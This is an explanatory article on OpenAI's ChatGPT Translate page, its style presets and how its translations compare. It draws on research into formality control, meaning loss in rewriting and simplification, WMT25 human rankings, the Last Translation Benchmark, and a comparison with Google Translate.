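
Choosing one of the four presets (more fluent, business formal, for a child, or for an academic audience) also takes visitors to the chat. Tom's Guide words the child preset as "as if you're explaining it to a child," while Neowin has "Explain like I'm 5," which asks for a more drastic change if the model takes it literally.

The fluent and business presets mainly adjust the wording. A letter can become more formal without losing any content. The child and academic presets are meant for different readers, so they may change the content too. Someone explaining a contract to a child leaves out clauses and adds comparisons, and someone writing for academics may add precision the original lacked.

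According to Tom's Guide, a preset fills in a prompt that includes the original text. ChatGPT therefore probably translates the text again instead of editing the translation on the page, so the new version may differ in more than style. Users can adjust the prompt, according to heise online's *OpenAI now has its own translation service with ChatGPT Translate*. They could, for example, ask for a children's version that keeps all the dates.

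### One request in four styles

Suppose someone writes to a colleague, "Can you send me the updated sales figures by Friday? The March numbers may be wrong." German has an informal "you" ("du"), used with friends, family and many colleagues, and a formal one ("Sie"). The English doesn't show which one fits, so any translator has to guess. The German in this table is an illustration, not output from ChatGPT Translate.

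| Style | German | Meaning in English | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain translation | Kannst du mir bis Freitag die aktualisierten Verkaufszahlen schicken? Die Zahlen für März könnten falsch sein. | Can you send me the updated sales figures by Friday? The numbers for March could be wrong. | "You" becomes "du" |
| More fluent | Schickst du mir bitte bis Freitag die aktuellen Verkaufszahlen? Die Märzzahlen stimmen vielleicht nicht. | Will you please send me the current sales figures by Friday? The March numbers may not be right. | Adds "please"; "updated" becomes "current" |
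| Business formal | Könnten Sie mir bitte bis Freitag die aktualisierten Verkaufszahlen zukommen lassen? Die Angaben für März sind möglicherweise fehlerhaft. | Could you please let me have the updated sales figures by Friday? The information for March may contain errors. | "Du" becomes "Sie"; more polite |
| For a child | Schickst du mir bis Freitag die neue Liste, auf der steht, wie viel wir verkauft haben? Ein paar Zahlen sind vielleicht falsch. | Will you send me the new list that shows how much we have sold, by Friday? A few numbers may be wrong. | Explains "sales figures"; drops March |
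| Academic audience | Die weitere Auswertung erfordert bis Freitag die aktualisierten Verkaufszahlen, da die Daten für März möglicherweise fehlerhaft sind. | Further analysis requires the updated sales figures by Friday, since the data for March may contain errors. | No longer addresses anyone; adds an analysis and a reason |

The business version keeps every fact, but if the two colleagues already call each other "du," a sudden "Sie" may sound cold or annoyed. The child's version leaves the colleague unsure which numbers to check. The academic version might not get a reply, because it no longer contains a request.

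### Formality settings in earlier tools

Researchers were working on the "du" and "Sie" problem a decade before OpenAI's page. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, pointed out that software translating from English can't easily predict the right polite form, and ran a pilot study on letting users control it. *Sockeye 3* (2022) describes a later system that learned from translations labeled by formality, with a special prefix on the source text to set the level. Adding this control barely affected general quality. On one English-to-German test, a standard score for overlap with human translations fell from 42.1 to 41.4.

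By default, DeepL's translator detects the formality of the source text and carries it over. Pro customers can instead choose formal or informal from a menu, according to DeepL's help pages. The setting changes pronouns and related words. In DeepL's example, "Thank you for using DeepL Pro!" becomes "Vielen Dank, dass Sie DeepL Pro verwenden!" in the formal version and "Danke, dass du DeepL Pro benutzt!" in the informal one. DeepL's writing tool also has business and academic styles, similar to two of OpenAI's presets.

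So Slator was right that control over tone wasn't new. Discussing a translation with the tool wasn't new either, since DeepL had announced an interactive feature called Clarify for its business customers in March 2025. OpenAI's contribution was to offer these options to ordinary users for free and let them ask for any style they could describe. But the effect of such a request is less predictable than that of a switch that changes only pronouns and related words.

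### How reliably do language models control register?

A translation can be accurate and still come across badly. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) gives an Indonesian line in which the speaker tells someone called Zhiya that they can't change the past. Google Translate's Korean version conveyed that but met only 2 of the 23 criteria for the scene because it was too cold.

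Researchers tested ten systems on 5,624 scenarios from film and television subtitles in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a checklist for each scenario and judged the translations against it. Every system did best on literal meaning, worse on tone and intent, and worst on social fit, such as using the right honorifics.

Seven language models did better on a set of difficult translation scenarios when they had more detailed instructions. They met 36.4% of the criteria when the prompt only asked for a translation, 40.3% when it described the situation, 49.0% when it included a structured brief, and 51.3% when it included notes on the two languages and cultures. Users who explain what they want should get better results, although the models still missed about half of the criteria in these hard cases.

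*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* includes OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a model closer to the ones in ChatGPT. It translated English sentences into French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese, with and without a short instruction about audience and tone, and a Gemini model rated how well each result suited its purpose. The instruction raised the average score from 85.3 to 95.7 out of 100, but the gains depended on the kind of text. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, instructions raised the score for French social media posts by 21 points but lowered it by about 1 point for news, which is already fairly formal.

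The same study tested formality without using another model as a judge. When the prompt named a register, Gemma used the right one about 95% of the time across eight languages, where chance would be 50%. That figure excludes translations with no recognizable marker of formality, which made up more than a quarter of the German translations in one version of the test. Without any instruction, the German translations that had a marker were formal for 78% of call-center sentences and 11% of sentences from casual chats, so the model was already adjusting to the content.

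Describing the situation worked almost as well as naming the register, at 93%, after the researchers replaced one scenario. In the original scenario, two strangers talked on a public forum, and the researchers expected formal language. Gemma used formal German only 7% of the time, evidently because Germans tend to say "du" to strangers online, so its choice fit the convention better than the researchers' expectation did. A user who chooses "business formal" doesn't give the model a description of the situation.

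In French, Gemma also scored highest for suitability when given both the context and the desired style (98.3), compared with 95.4 for context alone, 95.2 for style alone and 89.0 with no instruction. A preset supplies only the style or the type of reader, so it is worth adding who is writing to whom.

This matters especially in languages with elaborate polite forms. According to TechRound, one example on OpenAI's page was rewriting an English email into polite Japanese business language. But *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) notes that systems translating from English into Japanese often sound too casual or misuse honorifics unless they have explicit instructions. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on such an email, and its fuller prompts identified the sender as an American subordinate and the reader as a Japanese supervisor. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*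 (2025) found a problem in Hindi too, with honorifics in 56.1% of GPT-4o's translations, compared with 86.6% on Wikipedia, though GPT-4o is now an old model.

A model specially trained for translation wouldn't necessarily do better. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026), which tested formality among other things, reports that such training can weaken a language model's ability to follow translation-specific requests, and that general methods for preventing forgetting don't preserve it. That would be a sensible reason to leave restyling to the general chatbot, but OpenAI hasn't said it was the reason.

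### What polishing does to the meaning

Even light editing can change a claim, so the "more fluent" preset could alter the meaning even though it looks like the safest of the four. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues had three language models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready." Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, was told to correct only the grammar, but it removed "perhaps" and swapped the benefits and drawbacks, so the reason contradicted the conclusion.

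The models rewrote far more than the students did. Even when the prompt asked for minimal edits, they cut the number of pronouns by 31% to 56%, while the students' own revisions typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models had received an expert's comments on each draft, which may have encouraged larger changes, but the students had the same comments.

Shorter texts seem to keep their meaning better. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) used models to correct the grammar or improve the flow of claims from machine learning papers, with an extra instruction to preserve the meaning. Annotators agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon, though they disagreed about which claims had changed. A single claim has less to rearrange than an essay, and the extra instruction may have helped. Models can also cut material from longer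 arguments. In *CLEAR* (2025), they shortened the arguments they were improving by about 5% to 37% on average.

All of this editing took place within one language. In translation, it is harder to say what counts as a change of meaning, as an example from *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* shows. Gemma first translated "I am glad that you agree" as "Je suis content(e) que vous soyez d'accord," which is correct but stiff. When asked for a casual, sarcastic message between friends, it wrote "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement." The last word suggests the friend took a while to agree, which isn't in the English. It suits the sarcasm, but someone who asked only for a friendlier tone might not want it.

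The scores in that study show the same difficulty. When the Gemini judge was given the style instruction, it rated the meaning of Gemma's French translations 2.4 points higher if they were made with the instruction than without it. When it was given only the English and the French, it rated them 2.3 points lower. The researchers suggest that a judge without the reason for a change tends to treat it as a departure from the source. They had no human ratings for the second comparison, so it is unclear which score is closer to what a reader would think.

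### What simplifying leaves out

A patient's relative might well use the child preset on a hospital letter. In *Translate or Simplify First*, Dahan, Toledano and colleagues (2026) compared a single request for a simplified translation between English and French with requests that split translation and simplification into two steps.

One of their English sentences lists the ermine, the snowshoe hare and the cephalopod family as animals that change color. Given a single request, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite kept all three and replaced a technical phrase with "special cells in their skin." When it simplified first and translated afterward, it dropped the hare and changed the cephalopods to octopuses.

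People highly proficient in both languages rated a sample of GPT-3.5's output. On medical texts, translating and simplifying in a single prompt scored 0.06 for simplicity, on a scale from -2 to 2, and 1.20 for information removed, on a scale from 0 to 5. Translating first and simplifying in a separate prompt scored 0.51 and 1.74. The raters often disagreed, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the single prompt generally changed and simplified the text less. The child preset also uses a single prompt, so it may stay fairly close to the source. Asking the chat to simplify the result further is closer to the two-step method.

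Losses were much larger when models rewrote whole medical abstracts. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Prevalent knowledge omissions*, had six models rewrite 100 English abstracts for readers at middle-school or postgraduate level. They counted links between a disease and a related factor, such as a cause or a drug. The rewrites kept only about half of these links, and about 10% of their links were new. One model linked heart attacks to a gene mutation that the source hadn't mentioned.

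The middle-school versions lost more than the postgraduate ones, but the postgraduate versions also lost a great deal, so the academic preset may not preserve every detail. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, dated from 2025 or earlier and were not translating, so the loss in ChatGPT today could be smaller.

Leaving things out can be the right choice. *AI‐driven simplification of surgical reports in gynecologic oncology* (2025) argues that simplifying a report may inherently make it less complete, and patients in the study overwhelmingly preferred GPT-4's simpler reports. In *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting*, patient representatives also preferred a model's versions to those written by human professionals, but both experts found the human versions more complete. These patients may have judged clarity better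 than the experts, but they were poorly placed to notice a missing warning.

Additions are harder to justify. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) reports that a model can add large, convincing fabrications even when simplifying a single line.

### Can users check by asking?

The main objection to restyling is that someone who can't read German would miss every change in the table above. But refusing to restyle doesn't solve the problem, because the same person couldn't tell that a literal translation was rude.

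Users can ask ChatGPT what it changed, and Chen and Wang's study gives some support for doing so. They used GPT-4 to compare the facts in the original and rewritten abstracts, and when they checked 30% of its work by hand, they found errors in less than 10%. A language model can therefore find many omissions if it has both texts and a precise task. But the researchers could read both texts and correct its mistakes, whereas a user who doesn't know the target language has to trust the answer.

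Fixing the omissions was harder than finding them. When Chen and Wang added instructions aimed at the most common kinds of loss, the shares of kept, lost and added facts mostly moved by less than 10 percentage points. They didn't test the more natural follow-up of asking the model to restore a specific missing fact. That request is easier, but the user has to know that the fact is missing.

Simplifying a text in smaller pieces may prevent some of the loss. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* (2025), medical experts judged the result complete in 78% of ratings when the model simplified the whole text at once, and in 92% when it worked section by section. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the section-by-section versions were judged correct slightly less often, in 80% of ratings compared with 85%.

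A user could also ask ChatGPT to translate the German back into English. With the child's version of the email, this would show that March had disappeared. It wouldn't show the switch from "du" to "Sie" in the business version, because both translate as "you." The user would have to know that German makes this distinction and ask about it separately.

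## How good are the translations?

The most useful evidence would be a controlled test in which people scored translations from the ChatGPT Translate page. The reporters who tried the page in January 2026 typed in a few phrases and described the results, but didn't score them. Three of the most detailed recent studies of machine translation tested OpenAI's models directly, not the page. Their results are only indirect evidence about the page, which may use a different model version, prompt and settings.

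The model version, the prompt and the settings can each change the result a good deal. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) gave 911 difficult texts to three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which handled 34%, 21% and 18% of them correctly. GPT-5.4 scored higher when the prompt included a short note about audience and tone. The settings control, among other things, how long a model reasons before it answers.

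### How do people score a translation?

The most detailed of the common methods is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Trained people mark each error in a translation, note its type (such as a mistranslation or a grammar mistake) and decide how serious it is. In the standard weighting, a major error carries a penalty of 5 points, a minor one 1 and a punctuation error 0.1. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) also uses this weighting.

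Take a 100-word notice about a swimming pool. The translation has the pool closing on Tuesday instead of Thursday, which is a major error because people will turn up on the wrong day. It also has a misspelled word, a wrong article and a clumsy phrase, all minor. The penalty is 1 × 5 + 3 × 1 = 8 points. Some researchers report this as a score of −8. Others, including Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, work out the penalty per 100 words and subtract it from 100:

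100 − (8 ÷ 100) × 100 = 92

The same four errors in a 50-word notice would give a score of 84. Zainaldin and colleagues also use a third severity level, critical, which deducts 25 points. If the judges rated the wrong day as critical, the 100-word notice would drop from 92 to 72. On that study's scale, a reader can get the gist of a translation that scores 92, but anything below 87 is unreliable, so one severity rating could determine whether the notice passes.

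Whether a translation contains an error, and how serious the error is, is often debatable. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (Wang, Arnoult and Kamran, 2026) gives the example of a Chinese sentence that says a woman is the person in charge of a project. The sample annotation marks a major error in the translation "She is responsible for this project," though many readers would accept it.

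Automatic metrics replace the judges with software, which either measures how much wording a translation shares with a human one or uses a neural network trained to predict human scores. They are poor at telling good translations apart, because the differences are small and people themselves disagree about them. Wang and colleagues trained one such network on human scores for translations from Chinese into English. Its correlation with human scores was 0.47 across all the passages (1 would be perfect agreement), but only 0.02 among the best ones, which made up more than half. A narrower range of scores usually weakens a correlation, but 0.02 is close to no correlation at all.

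In October 2026, Almaghout and colleagues at Apple published a study of whether language models could do the judges' job. They compared the errors marked by people and by four models in three sets of translations, including a collection of long web texts in 70 language pairs. For older English–German and Chinese–English test texts, they measured how often two sets of markings overlapped, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). The score was 0.51 for two people and 0.39 to 0.44 for a model and a person. For minor errors, it was 0.33 for two people and at most 0.17 for a model and a person.

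The overall scores covered 44 combinations of language pair and type of text. In 3 of them, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with each other. In 32, its agreement was significantly worse. But agreement between people was also poor, and for nearly all languages and types of text it was below the level that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions.

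A gap of a point or two between translation systems therefore means little. ChatGPT may also be unreliable at grading translations, since a model can miss small mistakes and flag things that people accept. In Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o with a simple prompt marked an average of 3.3 errors per passage, compared with 1.6 for people.

### How did OpenAI's models rank at WMT?

WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation, runs a contest in which people judge the translations. By 2024 the texts had become too easy. According to *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025), the best system for each language almost always scored between 90 and 100, and the top systems from English into Spanish made hardly any errors. The organizers therefore chose most of the 2025 texts by using software to predict which documents would be hard to translate.

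*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems. The English source texts were newspaper opinion pieces, threads from the social network Mastodon, automatic transcripts of YouTube clips and an amateur story, with about 9,000 words of each. People judged the translations in 16 language pairs. For 14 of these, they used a simpler method than MQM, marking each error as minor or major and then choosing a score from 0 to 100 themselves. Depending on the language, the judges were professional translators, linguists, students or paid crowd workers.

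The table gives average scores for ten of the pairs. ONLINE-B is a commercial translation service whose name WMT keeps secret. Different people judged each language, so scores can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Language pair | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human translation | ONLINE-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Serbian | 92.5 | 94.2 | 88.7 | 90.6 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 92.1 | 92.9 | 90.1 | not judged |
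| English to Chinese | 84.0 | 83.8 | 82.1 | not judged |
| English to Japanese | 83.7 | 85.8 | 89.2 | 78.0 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 82.8 | 94.9 | 92.6 | 67.2 |
| English to Italian | 79.0 | 79.4 | none | not judged |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 60.6 | 78.5 | 1.7 |
| English to Russian | 76.2 | 83.4 | 70.5 | not judged |
| English to Estonian | 72.2 | 78.8 | 83.1 | 60.2 |
| English to Icelandic | 68.0 | 77.6 | 87.5 | 51.8 |

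Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. With human translations excluded, it was in the top group (systems whose likely ranks overlap) in 14 of the 16 language pairs. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, was in the top group in four: Czech to Ukrainian, and English to Italian, Japanese and Egyptian Arabic. It was often close behind Gemini, and in Egyptian Arabic it was the best system, well ahead of Gemini. Gemini had its reasoning mode switched on, and Kocmi and colleagues couldn't tell how much that helped.

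Dranch (2025), in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, explains that names beginning with ONLINE stand for commercial engines such as Google Translate and DeepL. GPT-4.1 scored higher than one of these engines, ONLINE-B, in all six language pairs where people judged both, though narrowly in Serbian. But ONLINE-B scored higher than Anthropic's Claude 4 in Serbian, Estonian and Icelandic, so Dranch's conclusion that the commercial engines scored below large language models on every task is too strong.

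Language models built specifically for translation can also do well. Shy-hunyuan-MT, an openly published one, scored higher than GPT-4.1 in 6 of the 15 language pairs where people judged both, including Russian, Chinese and Czech. It had ranked first on automatic metrics in every pair but one, but those rankings turned out to be misleading. Its developers had used metrics of the same kind to train it. Before the human judging, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) had warned that automatic rankings could favor systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations.

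GPT-4.1 scored higher than the human translation in 6 of the 14 language pairs that had both, but this doesn't mean it translates better than a careful professional. WMT pays professionals for its human translations, but Kocmi and colleagues point out that these may not be checked as thoroughly as a published book or a sworn translation. The judging was also uneven. Two people scored all the English-to-Ukrainian translations, averaging 23 seconds per passage, while the 40 judges for Japanese averaged 89 seconds.

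A researcher with translation experience rechecked part of the Serbian results and found that the official judges had missed some words that don't exist in Serbian and marked some correct passages as wrong. The researcher then re-marked nine translations of 40 documents. Gemini, GPT-4.1, Shy-hunyuan-MT and the human translator still ranked near the top, but ONLINE-B and Claude fell. The broad ranking therefore seems more reliable than the individual scores.

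The 2026 contest should be more relevant to ChatGPT Translate. WMT (2026) announced 23 language pairs and planned to attach instructions to the texts, such as a request for formal language, and count any failure to follow them as a translation error. The conference met in Budapest on October 28 and 29, and *Pearmut* (2026), a paper about the judging software, lists the official findings as forthcoming. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on a translation model from Cohere, gives an early indication of how hard the texts were. People judged the same strong system on the 2024 and 2026 texts. In languages with plenty of training data, the 2024 texts were nearly solved, while the 2026 texts were much harder. The comparison is approximate because the two groups of judges differed slightly. WMT also planned to include fewer commercial models than before, which may limit what can be learned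 about OpenAI's.

### The Last Translation Benchmark

Zouhar and colleagues collected only texts that current systems translate badly. Between May and September 2026, 260 people contributed to their Last Translation Benchmark. A contributor enters a text, writes a correct translation and sees how up to ten systems translate it. The contributor then writes rules based on what the systems got wrong. The example counts only if the human translation satisfies every rule and at least eight of ten systems break one. A second person who knows both languages checks that the example is fair.

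One example is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Czech has different words for male and female nurses, and the record shows that these two are men, but GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Google Translate all used the female word. The rule describes this mistake, so a language model can check for it fairly well even if it would have made the same mistake itself.

The first version has 3,456 examples in 109 languages, and almost three quarters of them are translations into English. Most are short, and the average length is 19 words. The table shows results for the 911 written examples that Zouhar and colleagues selected for comparing systems. Google's Gemma 4 checked the translations against the rules, and also graded them from 0 to 100 without access to the rules.

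| Translator | Passed every rule | Grade without the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Human contributor | 99.1% | 78.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | 87.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.0% | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17.7% | 85.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.7% | 80.4 |
| TranslateGemma | 8.5% | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6.7% | 77.3 |
| Google Translate | 2.9% | 61.9 |

Without the rules, Gemma gave all three versions of GPT-5.6 better grades than the human translations. Automatic metrics were no more reliable. One metric that predicts quality without a reference translation gave Google Translate 69.8 and the human contributors 60.3, but people who judged a sample of 317 examples gave Google Translate 39.4 and the contributors 81.4.

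The pass rates are low by design and don't show how often a system fails on ordinary text. Contributors made an average of 10 attempts before they had an example that counted, which suggests that failures took some effort to find. An example counted only if most of the systems that contributors could see, such as Google Translate and GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on it, which put those systems at a disadvantage. Contributors couldn't see GPT-5.6 Luna or TranslateGemma, a Google model built for translation, so those two weren't at the same disadvantage. Sol still did much better than Luna, so the difference between them is probably real.

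It is also unclear how much the errors matter to anyone but the contributor. Before the people who judged the sample saw the rules, they scored the human translations only slightly higher than Gemini's, 81.4 to 77.0. After they saw the rules, the gap widened to 90.8 against 68.1. Some judges had presumably overlooked real mistakes, such as the wrong gender for the nurses. In other cases, the contributor may have cared about a detail that wouldn't matter to most readers.

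In an extra experiment, the models were given the rules before they translated, and their average pass rate rose from 7.2% to 89.8%. When they had to write their own rules first, it reached only 12.9%. The models could usually produce the right translation but failed to identify the problem on their own. Someone who uses ChatGPT Translate and expects an ambiguity would therefore do better to move to the chat and point it out, for example by adding that both nurses are men.

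### Rare terms and languages with little data

A February 2026 study by Zainaldin and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the work of Galen, a Greek physician of the second century. If Sash Zats was right that the translation page ran on GPT-5, this is the closest of these tests to the page as it was in January, although few visitors would have used it to translate ancient Greek.

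Ten passages of about 215 words each came from *On Mixtures*, a theoretical work with two recent English translations. Another ten came from a book of drug recipes that had never appeared in English. At least two specialists graded each translation without knowing which model had produced it, then met to settle their disagreements. The average MQM score was 95.2 for the theoretical work and 79.9 for the recipes. GPT-5 came last on both, with 92.3 and 74.9, and Gemini came first, with 97.1 and 83.4.

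Two recipe passages full of obscure ingredients caused most of the drop. On one, GPT-5 made 13 critical errors. Each carried a 25-point penalty, for a total of 325 points in a passage of just over 200 words, so GPT-5 scored 0. Gemini scored 65.8 on the same passage. Without these two passages, the recipe average rises to 91.4.

Passages with rarer technical terms scored lower (correlation −0.97). With so few passages, two extreme ones can produce much of that correlation. But the kinds of error also support the explanation that rare terms lower the scores, since about three quarters of the errors in the recipes involved terminology, compared with 44% in the theoretical work.

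Memorization may have helped with *On Mixtures*, because the models could have seen its published translations in training. Their translations of it were much closer in wording to the published ones than their recipe translations were to the specialists' own, even among passages of similar quality. Memorization can't fully explain the results, though, because the models also did well on most of the recipe passages, which had no published translation.

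The results were also uneven, which an average doesn't show. GPT-5 scored 95 or more on four of the ten recipe passages, more than either of its rivals, but the other six each had at least one critical error. Someone who couldn't read Greek could not easily have told which translations had these errors, but they could have looked for unusual technical terms in the source text as a warning sign. Zainaldin and colleagues suggest the same sign could work in other specialized fields.

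In modern languages, the amount of training data makes a clear difference. At WMT, GPT-4.1 was 5.5 points behind the human translation in Japanese, 10.9 behind in Estonian and 19.5 behind in Icelandic. Bhojpuri, spoken in northern India and Nepal, has little training data, but judges preferred Gemini's translation to the human one. GPT-4.1 was 12 points behind Gemini in Bhojpuri, so users of smaller languages may have more to gain from comparing tools.

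Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, had the worst results. Gemini came first with only 9.8 out of 100, and Kocmi and colleagues describe translation into Maasai as largely unusable. Systems often wrote Swahili instead, which many Maasai people speak but which belongs to a different language family. But the human translation scored only 9.6, and the judges agreed with each other less than for any other language. The human translation or the judging may have been flawed, so the scores don't reliably show how bad the systems were.

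Egyptian Arabic had a similar problem, as many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in news and official documents. Almaghout and colleagues estimate that 60% of the translations were in the wrong variety. The judges gave those a zero, as instructed, which explains ONLINE-B's 1.7. An Egyptian reader would still understand most of them. The four language models in Apple's study gave them high scores, even though their prompt also told them to give a zero. Anyone who needs a particular variety should name it in the chat and, if possible, have a native speaker check the result.

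The Last Translation Benchmark shows how translation can fail in smaller languages. A sentence in Hausa, a major West African language, says that it is raining torrentially this season. GPT-5.4 Mini translated it as "This rainy season, the rain falls in patches." That is nearly the opposite of the original meaning, but the English is fluent, so a reader would have no reason to doubt it. ChatGPT Translate may not offer many of these languages. If it still supports the 47 languages OpenAI reported in January, more than half of the benchmark's 109 are missing.

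### Do OpenAI's models handle idiom, tone and culture well?

OpenAI presents its models as good at idiom, tone and cultural context. The claim about idioms is fair in comparison with older translation software, since even GPT-3 translated them less literally than Microsoft's neural system did. There is weaker evidence that the models compare well with a good human translator.

The researcher who rechecked the Serbian results at WMT also marked passages that departed from the English wording but kept the meaning and sounded completely natural. These made up about 4% of the words in the human translation, about 3.5% in Gemini's and around 1% or less in GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1's Serbian translations were accurate but seldom used the kind of phrase a native writer would choose. This was one person's opinion of 40 documents in one language, and OpenAI has released several newer models since.

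Figurative language is still one of the main ways to make a current model mistranslate. In the Last Translation Benchmark, 1,086 examples are labeled "metaphor," more than any other specific difficulty, and 986 involve cultural knowledge. Two linguists devised the labels, and a language model applied them to the whole collection. One Greek example describes a power cut, a missed deadline and furious clients, and ends with an idiom that literally tells someone called Charalambos to cry, meaning that everything has gone wrong. Google Translate left the name in and produced nonsense. Gemma 4 treated the phrase as an idiom but chose "Cry me a river," which wrongly mocks the person complaining.

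Wordplay is even harder to translate. One Thai joke combines a picture of an unusually fat elephant with a pun on two words that sound alike, one of which means "elephant." The contributor translated it as "elephant? elefat!" GPT-5.4 Mini translated it as "Standing? Sitting!", which doesn't mention an elephant.

Cultural mistakes can be less obvious. In a Korean dialogue, a fruit seller calls an elderly customer "grandmother," a normal way to address an older stranger. Most of the models translated it as "Grandma," so an English reader would think the two were related. The contributor used "ma'am." A literal translation might suit a novel set in Korea, where readers expect some foreign customs, but would mislead readers in a message between strangers.

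Tone is difficult to measure. Almaghout and colleagues checked how often two people marked the same error of register, and their agreement score was 0.00. The score for omissions was 0.36, though register errors were rare in those texts, which makes agreement harder. A claim that a model gets the tone right is therefore hard to prove or disprove with a standard test. Tests that state the situation and the intended reader in advance are more informative. In Haznitrama and Oh's test of this kind, tone was a weak point for every system.

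OpenAI's own IndQA test grades answers to questions about Indian culture and everyday life, mostly in Indian languages, but doesn't measure translation. A good result would be mildly encouraging because this knowledge helps a translator, but a model could explain a festival correctly in Telugu and still mistranslate an invitation to it. The Last Translation Benchmark provides more direct evidence, with 299 examples involving Telugu and 178 involving Hindi. In one, the task was to translate a few lines of classical Telugu poetry into modern Telugu. The lines describe men who try to lift a great bow, fail and run away, but GPT-5.4 Mini's translation was about a forest and mountains.

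## How does it compare with Google Translate, and how did Google respond?

Google Translate has many features that ChatGPT Translate lacked when reporters tried it in January 2026. The two columns below describe the tools at different dates, because the detailed accounts of OpenAI's page come from its first weeks. OpenAI may have added some of the missing features since then.

| Function | ChatGPT Translate, January 2026 | Google Translate, late 2026 |
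|---|---|---|
| Languages | 25 at launch; 47 by January 29, by OpenAI's count | 249, including dialects and alternative scripts |
| Typed text | Yes | Yes |
| Spoken input | Only in a phone's browser | Yes |
| Photos and signs | Advertised but not working | Yes |
| Documents | Advertised but not working | Yes, including PDF, Word and PowerPoint files |
| Whole websites | No | Yes |
| Handwriting | No | Yes |
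| Live conversation | No | Yes, in more than 70 languages |
| Offline use | No | Yes, in the phone app |
| Apps | None | Android and iOS |
| Control over style | Four presets, then any request in ChatGPT | Alternative phrasings, explanations and follow-up questions, starting in the US and India |

Android Central's *Meet ChatGPT Translate* noted that the tool can't translate websites, and TechRound mentioned that it lacks handwriting and offline support. The lack of offline support matters most to travelers, who often need a translation where they have no signal or data is expensive.

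Google lists 249 languages, about five times as many as OpenAI's 47, although it counts some twice because they have two scripts. It added 110 of them in 2024 with the help of PaLM 2, one of its earlier large language models. Being listed doesn't guarantee that a language has good translations or every feature. Live conversation, for example, covers fewer than a third of the 249.

Ordinary ChatGPT fills many of the translation page's gaps. According to OpenAI, the chatbot accepts documents, spreadsheets, presentations and pictures. In October 2026, OpenAI added support for audio files for paying customers and a way to photograph several pages on an iPhone and combine them into one PDF. Someone with a five-page lease in Italian could scan it, ask for an English version and then ask when they would get their deposit back. Google Translate can translate a lease too, but ChatGPT is better suited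 to answering the question about the deposit. These are features of the chatbot, though, and the two-box translation page may not have gained them.

### Google's use of Gemini before the launch

Google began using its Gemini models to translate text in Translate and Search on December 12, 2025, about a month before reporters found OpenAI's page. In *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*, Yao (2025) promised better translations of idioms, slang and local expressions. In Google's example, someone complains that a man made his announcement first and "really stole my thunder." The Spanish translation conveys the idiom's meaning instead of translating "thunder" literally. It reads "me robó todo el protagonismo," which roughly means that he took all the limelight.

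OpenAI also advertised its page as good with idioms and context, much as Google had advertised its new translations a month earlier. Google's new translations were at first available only in the United States and India, between English and nearly 20 other languages. That was fewer than the 25 languages SiliconANGLE found working on OpenAI's page in January, so Google's big lead in languages came mostly from its older technology.

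Google called the translation quality state-of-the-art, citing the WMT25 contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall there, but the contest tested the model itself, and Google may use a different version or different settings in Translate. On the Last Translation Benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than Google Translate. The benchmark may have tested an older Google Translate engine, which could explain some of the gap, but the scores show that Google's best model and its translation product can give very different results.

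The new text translation was also slow to reach some countries. In mid-September 2026, *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】* (石井, 2026) reported that Android users in Japan could now choose between an "advanced" Gemini model and a "classic" one. The choice had not yet appeared there on the web or on iPhones. A Japanese user who compared the two companies' websites that summer may well have been comparing OpenAI's language model with Google's older system.

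In December, Google also announced a test version of live translation through headphones for Android users in the United States, Mexico and India. It said it was expanding its language lessons to nearly 20 more countries and adding a count of how many days in a row a user has practiced.

### TranslateGemma

Google's next release was for developers and researchers. In *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, Finkelstein, Caswell and colleagues (2026) describe a family of translation models that anyone can download and run. They submitted the report on January 13, 2026, one day before the first accounts of ChatGPT Translate appeared. They must have trained and tested the models before then, so TranslateGemma can't have been a reaction to ChatGPT Translate.

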